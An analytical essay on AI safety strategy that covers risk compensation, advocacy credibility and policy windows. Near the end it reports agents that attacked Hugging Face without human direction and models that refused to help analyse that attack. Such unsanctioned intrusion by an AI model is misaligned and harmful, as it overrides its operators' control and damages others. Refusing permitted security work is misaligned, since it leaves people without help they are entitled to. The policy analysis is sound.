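Gan estimates how much of the benefit of better safety research a race would destroy. Three developers compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe during a period in which AI advances from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. At the start, each puts half of its computing power into making AI more capable and 5% into safety. The probability of catastrophe is 75%, which is a judgement by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The table shows what happens if safety research is more or less productive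 than this baseline:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers don't respond | Share they choose to put into capabilities | Risk after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times baseline | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

When safety research becomes more productive than the baseline, developers speed up, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The rest remains, so the research is still worth doing. When safety research is less productive than the baseline, improving it makes developers slow down, because there is little point in waiting if nobody learns much about safety in the meantime. If safety research taught developers nothing, even a rule that bound all of them wouldn't slow them down.

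Gan also compares research with a binding rule on how much computing power companies may use for capabilities. The best rule would reduce the risk to 6%, but a period that lasts 18 months in the race would last almost six years. A rule that could delay progress by at most a year would reduce the risk to 47%, about as much as doubling the productivity of safety research. If one company followed the strictest rule alone, its rivals would slow down a little and the risk would fall to 57%. The forum post predicts a worse result from one company's caution, partly because it assumes that leaders pull ahead, which Gan leaves out. His figures describe one scenario, and he doesn't present them as estimates.

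*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises steadily, as it might if alignment research progressed. Faster safety progress makes the firms more likely to pace themselves, but both may still race in equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The firms are also more likely to pace themselves when running ahead of the threshold is more dangerous, so a method that only reduced that danger could encourage a race.

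### The doomed climber

The most extreme version of this worry doesn't depend on competition. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. It is kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher and she would fall further. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk. If a failure that kills at least 10,000 people is certain, and a more powerful AI would do more damage, then delaying the first such failure makes it worse, because AI will be more powerful by the time it happens.

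The argument depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose that without a safety measure there is a 90% chance of a failure that kills 10,000 people, and with it a 5% chance of one that kills 100,000. The measure makes a failure ten times deadlier but reduces expected deaths from 9,000 to 5,000. Cappelen and colleagues reply that people and institutions are fallible, and that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve as the possible damage grows. This is a good reason to doubt that safety will always keep up, but it doesn't make failure certain.

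Later failures also count, not just the first. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If someone can save only the village, doing so makes the first successful attack 15 times deadlier, but it is still right to save it. They answer that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That answer relies on people learning from a small disaster, but elsewhere Cappelen and colleagues doubt that learning can keep up with AI. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an EA Forum post, argues that more safety research is simply better if failures come in degrees, which would make the case for research stronger still.

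Cappelen and colleagues accept that some safety measures could be a great idea. In the climbing analogy, handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab them as she fell. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, who had only skimmed the paper, objected that the main safety proposal is to pause AI development. The argument doesn't apply to a pause, because a pause stops development. It applies best to methods that let developers build more powerful systems without making failures less harmful.

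### Which research needs enforcement?

Green-Lowe expects good technical methods to spread mostly on their own, because developers want AI that follows the spirit of their instructions. But methods that make AI more reliable are also the most likely to lead to risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes models more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which presents a way to inspect and adjust what happens inside a model, similarly acknowledges that companies or countries may race harder if people worry less about AI that deceives its developers.

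Researchers can reduce this danger by choosing what to work on. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends methods that improve safety by more than ordinary progress would, without making AI more capable in general. It also recommends reporting how a method affects both capabilities and safety. *Notes on risk compensation* favours work on systems that companies would deploy anyway over work that makes them willing to deploy systems they had considered too dangerous. The more dangerous systems still need research, especially if companies are likely to build them regardless.

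Where enforcement is weak, the best research to fund is probably research that reduces the performance lost by using safer designs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring this loss and then reducing it. One such design makes an AI system reason in a form that people can read. If this made a product 20% worse, few companies would choose it voluntarily, but many might accept a loss of 1%. A smaller loss would leave cautious companies less far behind and give reckless ones less reason to refuse the design. Some risk compensation would still occur, although in Gan's model most of the benefit remains.

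Unlike a technique that makes a system safer, a test that finds a dangerous ability doesn't by itself give the developer extra safety to trade for speed. It may even make the developer more careful, and it can help rival companies agree on how large the risk is. But companies in a race have good reason to skip a slow test, so a safety group that develops a test should plan how to get it required, either by doing the policy work itself or by finding a partner that will. The policy work also depends on the research, because a government can't require a test that nobody has designed.

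## Does advocacy cost credibility or provoke a backlash?

When a group starts to campaign, people may stop believing its research, and opponents may attack it harder than they otherwise would. Both effects are real, but experiments on scientists who speak out have mostly found small losses of trust, and some of the attacks on safety groups would have come anyway.

### Why people believe a group that doesn't campaign

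Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. She believes an independent testing group would warn her about 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If it warns her, she should raise her estimate to 79%. She assumes a campaign group, which wants her to act, would warn her about 95% of dangerous models but also 60% of harmless ones. Its warning should raise her estimate only to 40%. The campaign group may be just as careful as the testing group, but she can't easily check this.

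Trust is also easier to lose than to rebuild. Suppose the minister is 90% sure that a group is the independent kind. On the same numbers, two false alarms reduce that to 20%. The group then has to make five correct reports that a model is harmless before she is 90% sure again. Few safety groups publish that many reassuring results, and it may take her years to learn that the results were right.

A research group needs the trust of other researchers as well as the public. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats losing each kind of trust as a separate concern, because only other scientists can judge whether a finding is sound. If machine-learning researchers stop taking a safety group's papers seriously, officials who consult those researchers will probably hear about it.

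*What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* warns that people may trust science less if researchers mix it with advocacy, but that the risk is perhaps equally high if scientists keep quiet about a threat they think is extreme.

### Do scientists lose trust when they advocate?

The best-known experiment found that advocacy mostly didn't reduce a scientist's credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues showed US adults a Facebook post by a fictional climate scientist. There were 1,235 participants, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. In some versions the post only described new evidence, and in others it called for action or for a particular policy. One of the researchers reports in The Conversation that the scientist was just as credible when he argued for cutting emissions from coal plants, and lost credibility only when he called for more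 nuclear power stations.

This was a mild test, because participants read only one post and never saw the interview it advertised. They also rated all the posts as more scientific than political. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, welcomed the findings but warned colleagues not to treat them as permission to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

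Protest is a harder test of whether advocacy damages credibility. *Out of the labs and into the streets* (Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,856 Americans read about a climate protest. In some versions a scientist endorsed the protest, and in others the scientist joined it. Joining did not make the scientist less credible than endorsing did, but neither changed people's views on oil and gas drilling. The experiment can't show how much credibility either scientist would lose compared with one who stayed out of the protest.

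*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found that activism slightly reduced scientists' credibility. In the first experiment, 491 people read profiles of two environmental scientists. One gave public lectures and talked to the media, while the other attended rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical (by about 0.15 standard deviations), but found the activist's message just as persuasive. In the second experiment, with 636 people, the activist had engaged in civil disobedience and the other scientist only taught and did research. The activist again seemed less competent, and people also trusted the activist's whole field less.

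The first experiment may overstate how much credibility a careful organisation would lose through advocacy, because the activist told readers that there was no strong divide between the research and the activism, and a safety group can clearly separate the two.

Party politics is much more expensive. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate invented academics whose profiles included real political tweets. Compared with a politically neutral scientist, they found these losses:

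| Scientist's tweets | Loss of credibility | Loss of willingness to read the scientist's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Republican | 39% | 42% |
| Moderately Republican | 9% | 8% |
| Moderately Democratic | 7% | 4.5% |
| Strongly Democratic | 11% | 10.7% |

A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main results. The averages hide a partisan split. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally but rated Republican ones lower. A safety group that needs votes from both parties would be harmed by losing either one, even if its average rating barely changed.

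Alabrese and colleagues also surveyed 128 scientists, who expected a larger penalty than the experiment had found. If AI researchers make the same mistake, some of them are keeping quiet to avoid a penalty that is smaller than they expect.

A group's credibility also depends on what it asks for. Thürmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility by writing opinion pieces that suggested education campaigns, but not when the pieces recommended regulation. In a survey reported by Scientific American, only 62% of Americans and 51% of Germans supported scientists who advocate carbon taxes. AI safety groups usually want regulation, so they should expect the less favourable result.

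None of these experiments involved AI or government officials. Officials meet the same groups repeatedly and can check their claims, so a good record probably protects a group's credibility with them more than it would protect a stranger's on Facebook. But a young think tank can't draw on a university's reputation the way an academic scientist can.

### Self-censorship

Many safety groups say less than they believe to avoid losing trust. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie writes that almost all the think tanks whose staff talk freely to him about extinction are vaguer in public. His own group, CeSIA, removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional, which he now considers a mistake.

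Segerie's main example is a joint submission to an international consultation. About ten civil society organisations wrote it, and most of them had signed a public call for "red lines", limits that no AI developer should cross. The submission referred repeatedly to unacceptable risks but named none, not even cyber-attacks. The organisations wanted it to gain them access to officials, and feared that officials who disagreed about one named risk would dismiss the whole submission. Segerie hesitated for two weeks and pushed for it to name the risks, but CeSIA eventually declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named them.

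Segerie calls the other groups' choice defensible, and it could have been right if the letter led to meetings where they spoke more openly. But an official who reads only the letter can't tell which risks the groups want to prevent. He also argues that officials can't defend a recommendation once it becomes inconvenient if nobody explained the reason for it.

Still, he accepts that speaking out has drawbacks. He says there is a "glass ceiling" for pure advocacy organisations in international institutions, and that CeSIA gets into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because people see it as a serious organisation. He sometimes avoids being blunt in a first meeting.

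Green-Lowe thinks keeping a low profile fails. Politicians who believe a group is an ordinary national security think tank have no particular reason to call it in an AI emergency, and those who realise it isn't one have a reason not to trust it. He kept the list behind his staff count private only because many of the groups wanted to keep a low profile.

His argument is convincing about groups that hide what they work on, but less so about groups that are open about their subject and don't campaign. OpenAI let METR's researchers in after the Hugging Face attack, for example, and might have been less willing if METR had spent the previous year lobbying against the company.

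### Does seeking power invite resistance?

A group can provoke a backlash even if it keeps its reputation for accuracy. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that its actions tend to increase its power, whatever its members intend. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and preferring to hire people who already worry about AI. He thinks this tendency is stronger than in most advocacy movements because the community cares about effectiveness, feels great urgency and focuses on elites.

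Outsiders can't easily check anyone's motives, so they tend to resist whoever is gaining power, including people with good arguments. Ngo's examples are hostile journalism, criticism of billionaire donors and the movement for open-source AI. He expects the problem to grow, because more people highly skilled at power struggles will join in once control of AI looks valuable.

He recommends work that outsiders will probably see as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing any small group from gaining too much power through AI. He also wants the community to care more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He warns people against thinking it is their job to ensure that everything goes well, since this belief tempts them to control others.

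Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time, and readers pointed out that the company would benefit if safety groups had less influence. Others questioned his comparison with other movements, which he based on general features of the community rather than measurements. One critic argued that asking the US government to restrict AI doesn't give the person asking any real power. Ngo replied that most proposals for AI rules would let safety experts decide which models companies may release, and that outsiders react to this regardless of anyone's motives. This reaction is a good reason to give such decisions to an agency that safety groups don't staff or fund, but a weaker reason not to ask for the rules.

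In 2026, the members of Congress who had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control were almost evenly split between the parties, so careless advocates could still make AI more partisan. Segerie overstates the existing divide in answering this fear by saying that AI is already partisan. A later comment on the essay also goes too far in arguing that the essay's advice hardly matters, because any issue that becomes prominent in the American electoral system also becomes partisan and advocates must therefore choose between an obscure issue and a polarised one.

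Ngo has also argued that movements sometimes achieve the opposite of their goals, which he calls "pessimization". He describes three ways it can happen:

- An opponent deliberately harms whatever the movement values.
- The movement's ideas or tools help other people do what it fears, as when warnings about AI inspire a race to build it. Tests for dangerous AI abilities might also help companies build those abilities sooner.
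- The movement works against itself, for instance because its leaders would lose their position if somebody solved the problem.

*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that make no mistakes. Activists choose hard problems and face strong opponents, so they often lose, and to outsiders it can look as if they caused the defeat. They also have to form coalitions before they know which allies they will need. For example, people who oppose an oil refinery because they love the countryside may later oppose a solar farm. The post suggests comparing each movement with whatever would have replaced it. It argues that without the early AI safety community, the people thinking about advanced AI would have been optimists who barely noticed the danger.

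This is the right comparison, though it doesn't absolve the movement entirely. If safety advocates inspired the founding of an AI company, and somebody else would have founded a similar one two years later, the advocates are responsible for two years of extra progress, not the whole race. Ngo agreed that people could misuse his concept to demoralise anyone who tries and fails, but he still thinks the failures have something in common. He said that if he can't describe the mechanisms more precisely, that should count against the idea.

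### Attacks on safety groups

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article suggested that the fellows were pushing catastrophic risk up the agenda at the expense of other problems, and that this might benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), relaying the story in *Fortune*, described the influence as covert.

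The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. According to The New American, a strongly conservative magazine, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, whose founders had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy before they could set up their own legal entity. He also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. The same article quotes a critic, Raji, who argued that a licensing system for AI would entrench the few companies able to comply with it.

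The two sides agreed about the money but disagreed about who controlled the fellows and whom they served. The story was still getting coverage in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported on Horizon's links with effective altruism and its $2.9 million of initial funding from Open Philanthropy.

Horizon was placing staff rather than campaigning publicly, so avoiding advocacy would not have protected it. Its low profile may even have made the story more attractive, because nobody could have exposed a public campaign as covert.

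Anthropic faced a similar charge in October 2025, when David Sacks accused it of "regulatory capture", or bending regulation to serve its own interests. He said it was spreading fear and was largely to blame for a rush of state regulation that harmed start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company preferred a federal standard, and that the Californian law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, but it doesn't address the law's effect on Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic's support for state laws probably did provoke this attack. But Sacks also wanted light regulation for its own sake, and would have opposed those laws whoever supported them.

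The clearest case of a response to advocacy came in 2025, when OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several non-profits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk over the same plan. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena that asked for his private messages about a Californian AI safety bill. He saw this as intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief in support of Musk's case, and that OpenAI had reason to ask who was funding the group. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

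Asking about funding is normal in a lawsuit, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Encode probably wouldn't have received a subpoena if it had stayed out of the dispute, so most of this burden resulted from its advocacy. The subpoenas also hurt OpenAI, since one of its senior staff publicly criticised them.

Some attacks would happen even if a safety group kept quiet, so only the additional ones count against advocacy. Suppose a group has a 60% chance of facing a serious attack in a given year if it keeps quiet and a 75% chance if it campaigns. If an attack costs $200,000 in legal fees and lost time, campaigning raises the group's expected cost by $30,000, from $120,000 to $150,000. Nobody has measured the real probabilities. Groups also have a reason to underestimate the total damage, because some of it falls on others. Thürmer and colleagues found that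 one activist's civil disobedience reduced trust in a whole field, and a reckless AI campaign could likewise reduce trust in researchers who had no part in it.

### Do radical groups help or harm moderate ones?

In sociology, the radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's most extreme groups on its moderate ones. It can be positive, because the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or negative, because the public blames the whole movement for what the extreme groups do.

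Several studies have found that radical groups can help moderate ones in the same movement. Herbert Haines found that moderate American civil rights organisations received more outside money in the 1960s as radical groups became prominent. In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments with about 2,800 people, on animal rights and climate change. People became more supportive of a moderate group when another group in its movement used radical tactics, but not when that group only had radical demands.

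Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a British motorway for several days in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The increase is small, and other events that week could have contributed to it.

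Violent protest can provoke a backlash. Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% in counties near non-violent protests. He estimated that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans in 1968, probably enough to decide the election.

AI campaigners sometimes hope that demanding a complete halt will make modest rules look acceptable. The 2022 experiments give little support for this, because a lawful group with an extreme demand is radical in its aims but not its tactics. Such a group could still help by getting people to talk about the subject. One grantmaker at Open Philanthropy thought that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause had made another group's quieter conversations with European policymakers more productive.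 But AI safety groups would be unwise to copy Just Stop Oil's tactics for a gain of three points, because they need officials' trust more than most environmental groups do.

### Limiting the costs

If separate organisations do the testing and the campaigning, a minister who distrusts the campaigners can still trust the test results. This works only if outsiders believe the organisations are independent of each other. Horizon and Open Philanthropy were legally separate, but journalists treated them as one network because the money was easy to trace. A testing group is therefore more likely to be seen as independent if it has several funders, publishes their names and shares no directors with a campaigning group.

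Segerie points out that mature policy fields have both inside and outside voices. An inside group can also invite somebody blunter to speak. AI Safety Connect, which organises events alongside international AI summits, invited policymakers to meet Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.999%. Segerie says some of them left shaken. The organisers didn't have to endorse his estimate, but a sceptical official might still associate them with it.

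It also helps to make claims that an opponent can't easily discredit. Segerie's exact-word search of the UN submissions gave him a dramatic number, which a reader soon undermined. "Few submissions mention extinction" would have been less striking but much easier to defend. The experiments suggest that groups should also avoid party labels and expect to lose some trust when they recommend a disputed policy. They should still recommend policies, since officials can't act on a warning alone. A testing group can publish its results and let a separate campaign argue for the law.

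Groups shouldn't disguise their reasons. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends policies that serve a government's existing goals as well as safety, such as preparing for cyber-attacks on power and water supplies. She insists that the other benefit must be real and warns against promoting safety policies under false pretences. An official who discovers the deception will probably doubt the group's next proposal too.

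Finally, Segerie suggests that safety groups publish specific predictions. Correct predictions would earn them trust in the way the minister's testing group earns it, by giving people something to check. Officials would have reason to take these predictions seriously because the groups would have lost trust if they had been wrong.

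## Should political effort be spent now or kept for a crisis?

Politicians are most interested in AI just after something goes wrong. A safety organisation can campaign now, while few of them are interested, or save its money and contacts until an accident makes them listen. Two events in 2026 give some evidence about both choices.

### How policy windows open and close

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of such moments in 1984. He divided policymaking into three mostly independent streams: problems, where people notice that something is wrong; policy, where specialists work out solutions; and politics, which includes elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens briefly when the three come together. According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), a crisis can open one, and so can "policy entrepreneurs",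 people who work to attach a solution to a problem.

A policy solution usually has to exist before the problem gets attention, because attention moves on before anybody can design one. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as saying that good policy entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Even those with a solution ready often fail, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that many windows of opportunity open but most close before anyone can use them.

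The economist Milton Friedman reached a similar view from his own experience of promoting unpopular ideas. In a 1982 preface, which *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces, he argued that governments rarely change course without a crisis, and that in a crisis they pick up whatever ideas are "lying around".

A crisis in another policy area can also end a chance to pass legislation. Green-Lowe gives the example of a Patients' Bill of Rights that Congress was seriously considering in summer 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress turned to national security and dropped the bill.

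### The case for waiting

Governments regulated aviation after a series of crashes and tightened nuclear safety after the accident at Three Mile Island. If AI follows the same pattern, a group that campaigns early is working to win attention that an accident would later bring anyway.

The proposals may also improve with time. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an EA Forum post, quotes a sceptic who accepts that much stronger action may eventually be right, but who first wants more evidence of imminent danger and enough detail about it to write rules that would work. Leicht similarly suggests in *Threading the Needle*, a newsletter on AI politics, that governments might not be ready to regulate AI comprehensively.

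Failing early can also do harm. Green-Lowe disagrees with Leicht but credits him with one of the clearest versions of this worry. If even California won't enact a fairly modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere may decide the case for one is weak. An early campaign also shows the industry what it will have to fight and gives it time to raise money.

The last big window before 2026 supports some of this. Safety groups worked hard to use the attention that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but Leicht (2024) concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the window had been too small for their ambitions. President Biden's 2023 executive order required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump rescinded it soon after taking office. One of Green-Lowe's readers thought the order had also turned Republicans against AI safety. Green-Lowe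 replied that the Republicans' opposition was weak, but agreed that relying on one party had been careless.

### The case for acting early

Green-Lowe's main argument is that legislation takes a long time to have an effect. In May 2025 he estimated that a bill with strong bipartisan support would need at least six to nine months to pass. An agency would then have to hire staff and write detailed rules, and companies would need time to comply. A popular bill introduced that month might change what companies do by October 2027. If advocates first had to spend three years building support, the change would not come until 2030.

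He also expects AI companies to become harder to regulate as they grow, especially once the armed forces depend on their software. And he doubts that waiting avoids opposition. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, so somebody would notice a safety bill whenever it appeared. This is a good answer to the hope of passing a bill quietly, but a weaker one to the worry about money, since noticing a bill costs much less than funding a super PAC to defeat its sponsors.

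Even an obvious disaster may not persuade people who aren't ready for it. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, sets three conditions for a "warning shot", an accident that changes minds about AI:

1. It provides information that the person already believed would show AI to be dangerous and in need of urgent action.
2. The person can recognise this quickly.
3. It points to a suitable next step.

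Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that this minimises suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest. She concludes that advocates should do the same work whether or not they expect an accident, and that an accident will help their cause in proportion to that work.

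One reader thought a group that expects a crisis should change its behaviour a little. It might keep finished proposals in reserve, avoid blunt statements that would reduce its influence now but sound reasonable later, and get to know officials without pressing them for anything yet. Elmore agreed with all three suggestions, so the two differ little in practice. Green-Lowe is also closer to the waiting side than his argument suggests. He told a reader that his group's strategy had mainly been to draft legislation, talk to people about it and prepare for a crisis.

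In the comments on *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie accepted Friedman's point about ideas, but he thinks that governments in a crisis choose plans that already have champions and come from people they already trust. Without such preparation, he thinks, worse ideas win by default.

### What keeps its value?

An opponent can respond to a visible campaign before it matters. In the earlier contest, industry's response cancelled about a third of what the safety side gained by spending more. Industry has less to respond to when the safety side trains staff, drafts a bill or earns an official's trust, and may not have time to catch up in a crisis that lasts a few weeks.

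But preparation loses value while it waits. Staff leave, officials change jobs and drafts go out of date. Let *p* be the chance of a usable crisis each year and *d* the share of its value that unused preparation loses each year. If preparation is worth its full value in the first year, the share that an organisation can expect to have left when the crisis comes is:

*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

| Yearly chance of a crisis | Loses 10% a year | Loses 30% a year | Loses 50% a year |
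|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 15% | 10% |
| 20% | 71% | 45% | 33% |
| 50% | 91% | 77% | 67% |

A group could instead save its money for a crisis. Suppose the money keeps its value but buys only 40% as much in a crisis as it would have in advance, because the group can't find experienced lobbyists or build relationships in Congress within a few weeks. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 20%, the group should prepare early if preparation loses less than about 38% of its value a year. If the chance is 5%, the loss must be below about 8%.

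Waiting looks worse if it might become too late to act. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that AI causes a catastrophe or that the companies become too powerful to regulate. If the yearly chance of a usable crisis is 20% and preparation loses half its value each year, early preparation is worth 31% and saved money 27%. Without that danger, saved money is worth more, at 40% compared with 33%. The danger means that a usable crisis has to come fairly soon if it comes at all, so preparation has less time to lose value.

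The example gives preparation no value in ordinary years, but trained staff can win small improvements while they wait for a crisis. Green-Lowe thinks people learn advocacy only by doing it, and suggests that nervous beginners practise on less controversial bills or in state politics. An organisation can also make its preparation last longer. His group's model bill relied partly on thresholds for computing power, which new technology could make useless, so it proposed an office to keep them up to date. But the group was running out of money in 2025, a year before politicians' interest in AI safety rose sharply. The contacts of the people who wrote a bill are harder to keep than its text, which can stay on a website.

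### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes what the US government did next.

In early June, Trump ordered federal agencies to protect their networks against AI-assisted attacks and to set up a classified process for testing what frontier models can do in cyber-attacks. The order invited developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, but ruled out using it to create compulsory licences. Later that week, the government imposed export controls on Mythos and its public version, Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both models off for everyone until the controls ended two weeks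 later.

Earlier work by safety organisations may have contributed to the June order. Its request for early access resembles the requirement to share test results in Biden's order, so the idea seems to have survived the repeal of Biden's order as a voluntary measure. The export controls followed a discovery by Amazon, and Kahn and Forlini's account does not connect the controls with any safety group.

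Segerie's experience fits Elmore's first condition. Mythos made his meetings about cyber-attacks easier, but officials didn't start to worry about losing control of AI, a danger most of them had never seriously considered. He notes the June order doesn't address that danger or biological weapons. He tried to use the moment, but says CeSIA made mistakes and was too slow. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong analysis, suggests another reason for the narrow response. People who hear about AI cyber-attacks tend to ask for better defences, often AI-based ones, instead of slower development.

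### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents in July met Elmore's conditions better. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, pointed out that no human had directed it, nobody had intended it and it did real harm. Officials could understand that without a theory of misalignment. By 25 July, Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, thought people had become willing to discuss AI safety again, but warned that this willingness hadn't lasted after ChatGPT.

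People disagreed about the next step, which was Elmore's third condition. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory independent testing and incident disclosure. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted more open models without the restrictions that had stopped American companies' models from helping his staff analyse the attack. Those models had refused because the requests looked like hacking, so his staff had used a Chinese model that they could run themselves. Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance, which Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work* dismissed as no substitute for government rules.

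Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI revealed its own role five days later, but the public might have learned much less. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the case to argue for stronger duties to share such information. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two other incidents, in May and June, that became public only later. An accident can't open a policy window if nobody hears about it. A reporting law therefore makes other preparation more valuable, much as a higher yearly chance of a crisis does in the example.

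### What did the companies do?

OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says the company will slow or stop work on systems that it can't make safe enough, as its published safety framework requires. Safety researchers had spent years asking for such controls, so they may deserve some credit for the pauses. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and OpenAI would have had strong legal and commercial reasons to pause anyway.

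On 9 September Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, also called for compulsory national safety rules and endorsed four Californian bills. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and he says it reconsidered because AI had become so much more capable. The bills had already passed the legislature, so the endorsement could influence only the governor. Still, OpenAI endorsed bills that other people had written before it changed its mind, as Kingdon and Friedman would predict.

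### State laws

*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed two of the four bills in September. SB 813 requires a state agency to choose independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors by 2029. Neither includes the "kill switch" that the 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required.

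California provides the best evidence for acting early. Its legislators had bills ready when interest rose, and the defeat of SB 1047 hadn't stopped them from trying again with milder proposals. But the attack may have made little difference, because California had passed another frontier safety law, SB 53, in 2025 without an attack to prompt it. LaCasse doesn't say which organisations helped with the new bills. The origins of Illinois's SB 315 are even less clear. Lehane lists it among the state measures that OpenAI had already supported, and doesn't connect it with the attack.

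### Washington's response

On 31 July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) asked for an immediate congressional investigation of the attack. In September, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about plans for an investigation and asked 16 questions. Public Citizen's letter may have encouraged him, but he was already one of the Senate's most active members on AI and had introduced a bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal that would require pre-release tests for loss of control. This supports Segerie's view that champions need to be in place before a crisis, though it doesn't show that safety groups made Hawley one. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was also investigating AI companies by September, but it is unclear whether safety groups had anything to do with that.

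Safety specialists had a clearer role in a closed briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders planned for members of both parties. He invited Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the attack. Becoming that kind of witness takes longer than the few weeks after an accident.

The attempt to write a federal AI safety law shows how briefly a political opportunity can last. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. According to LaCasse, the negotiators were Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, and their main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had warned of human extinction. On 15 September, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described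 agreement as elusive and Trump as still opposed to regulation. By 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled.

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord that same day. It provides for outside audits, which safety organisations had wanted, but doesn't legally require companies to accept them. In mid-July, before OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, Bloomberg had reported that officials were reviewing a proposal for the industry to regulate itself through a standards body, as American stockbrokers do. It isn't known whether that proposal led to the accord.

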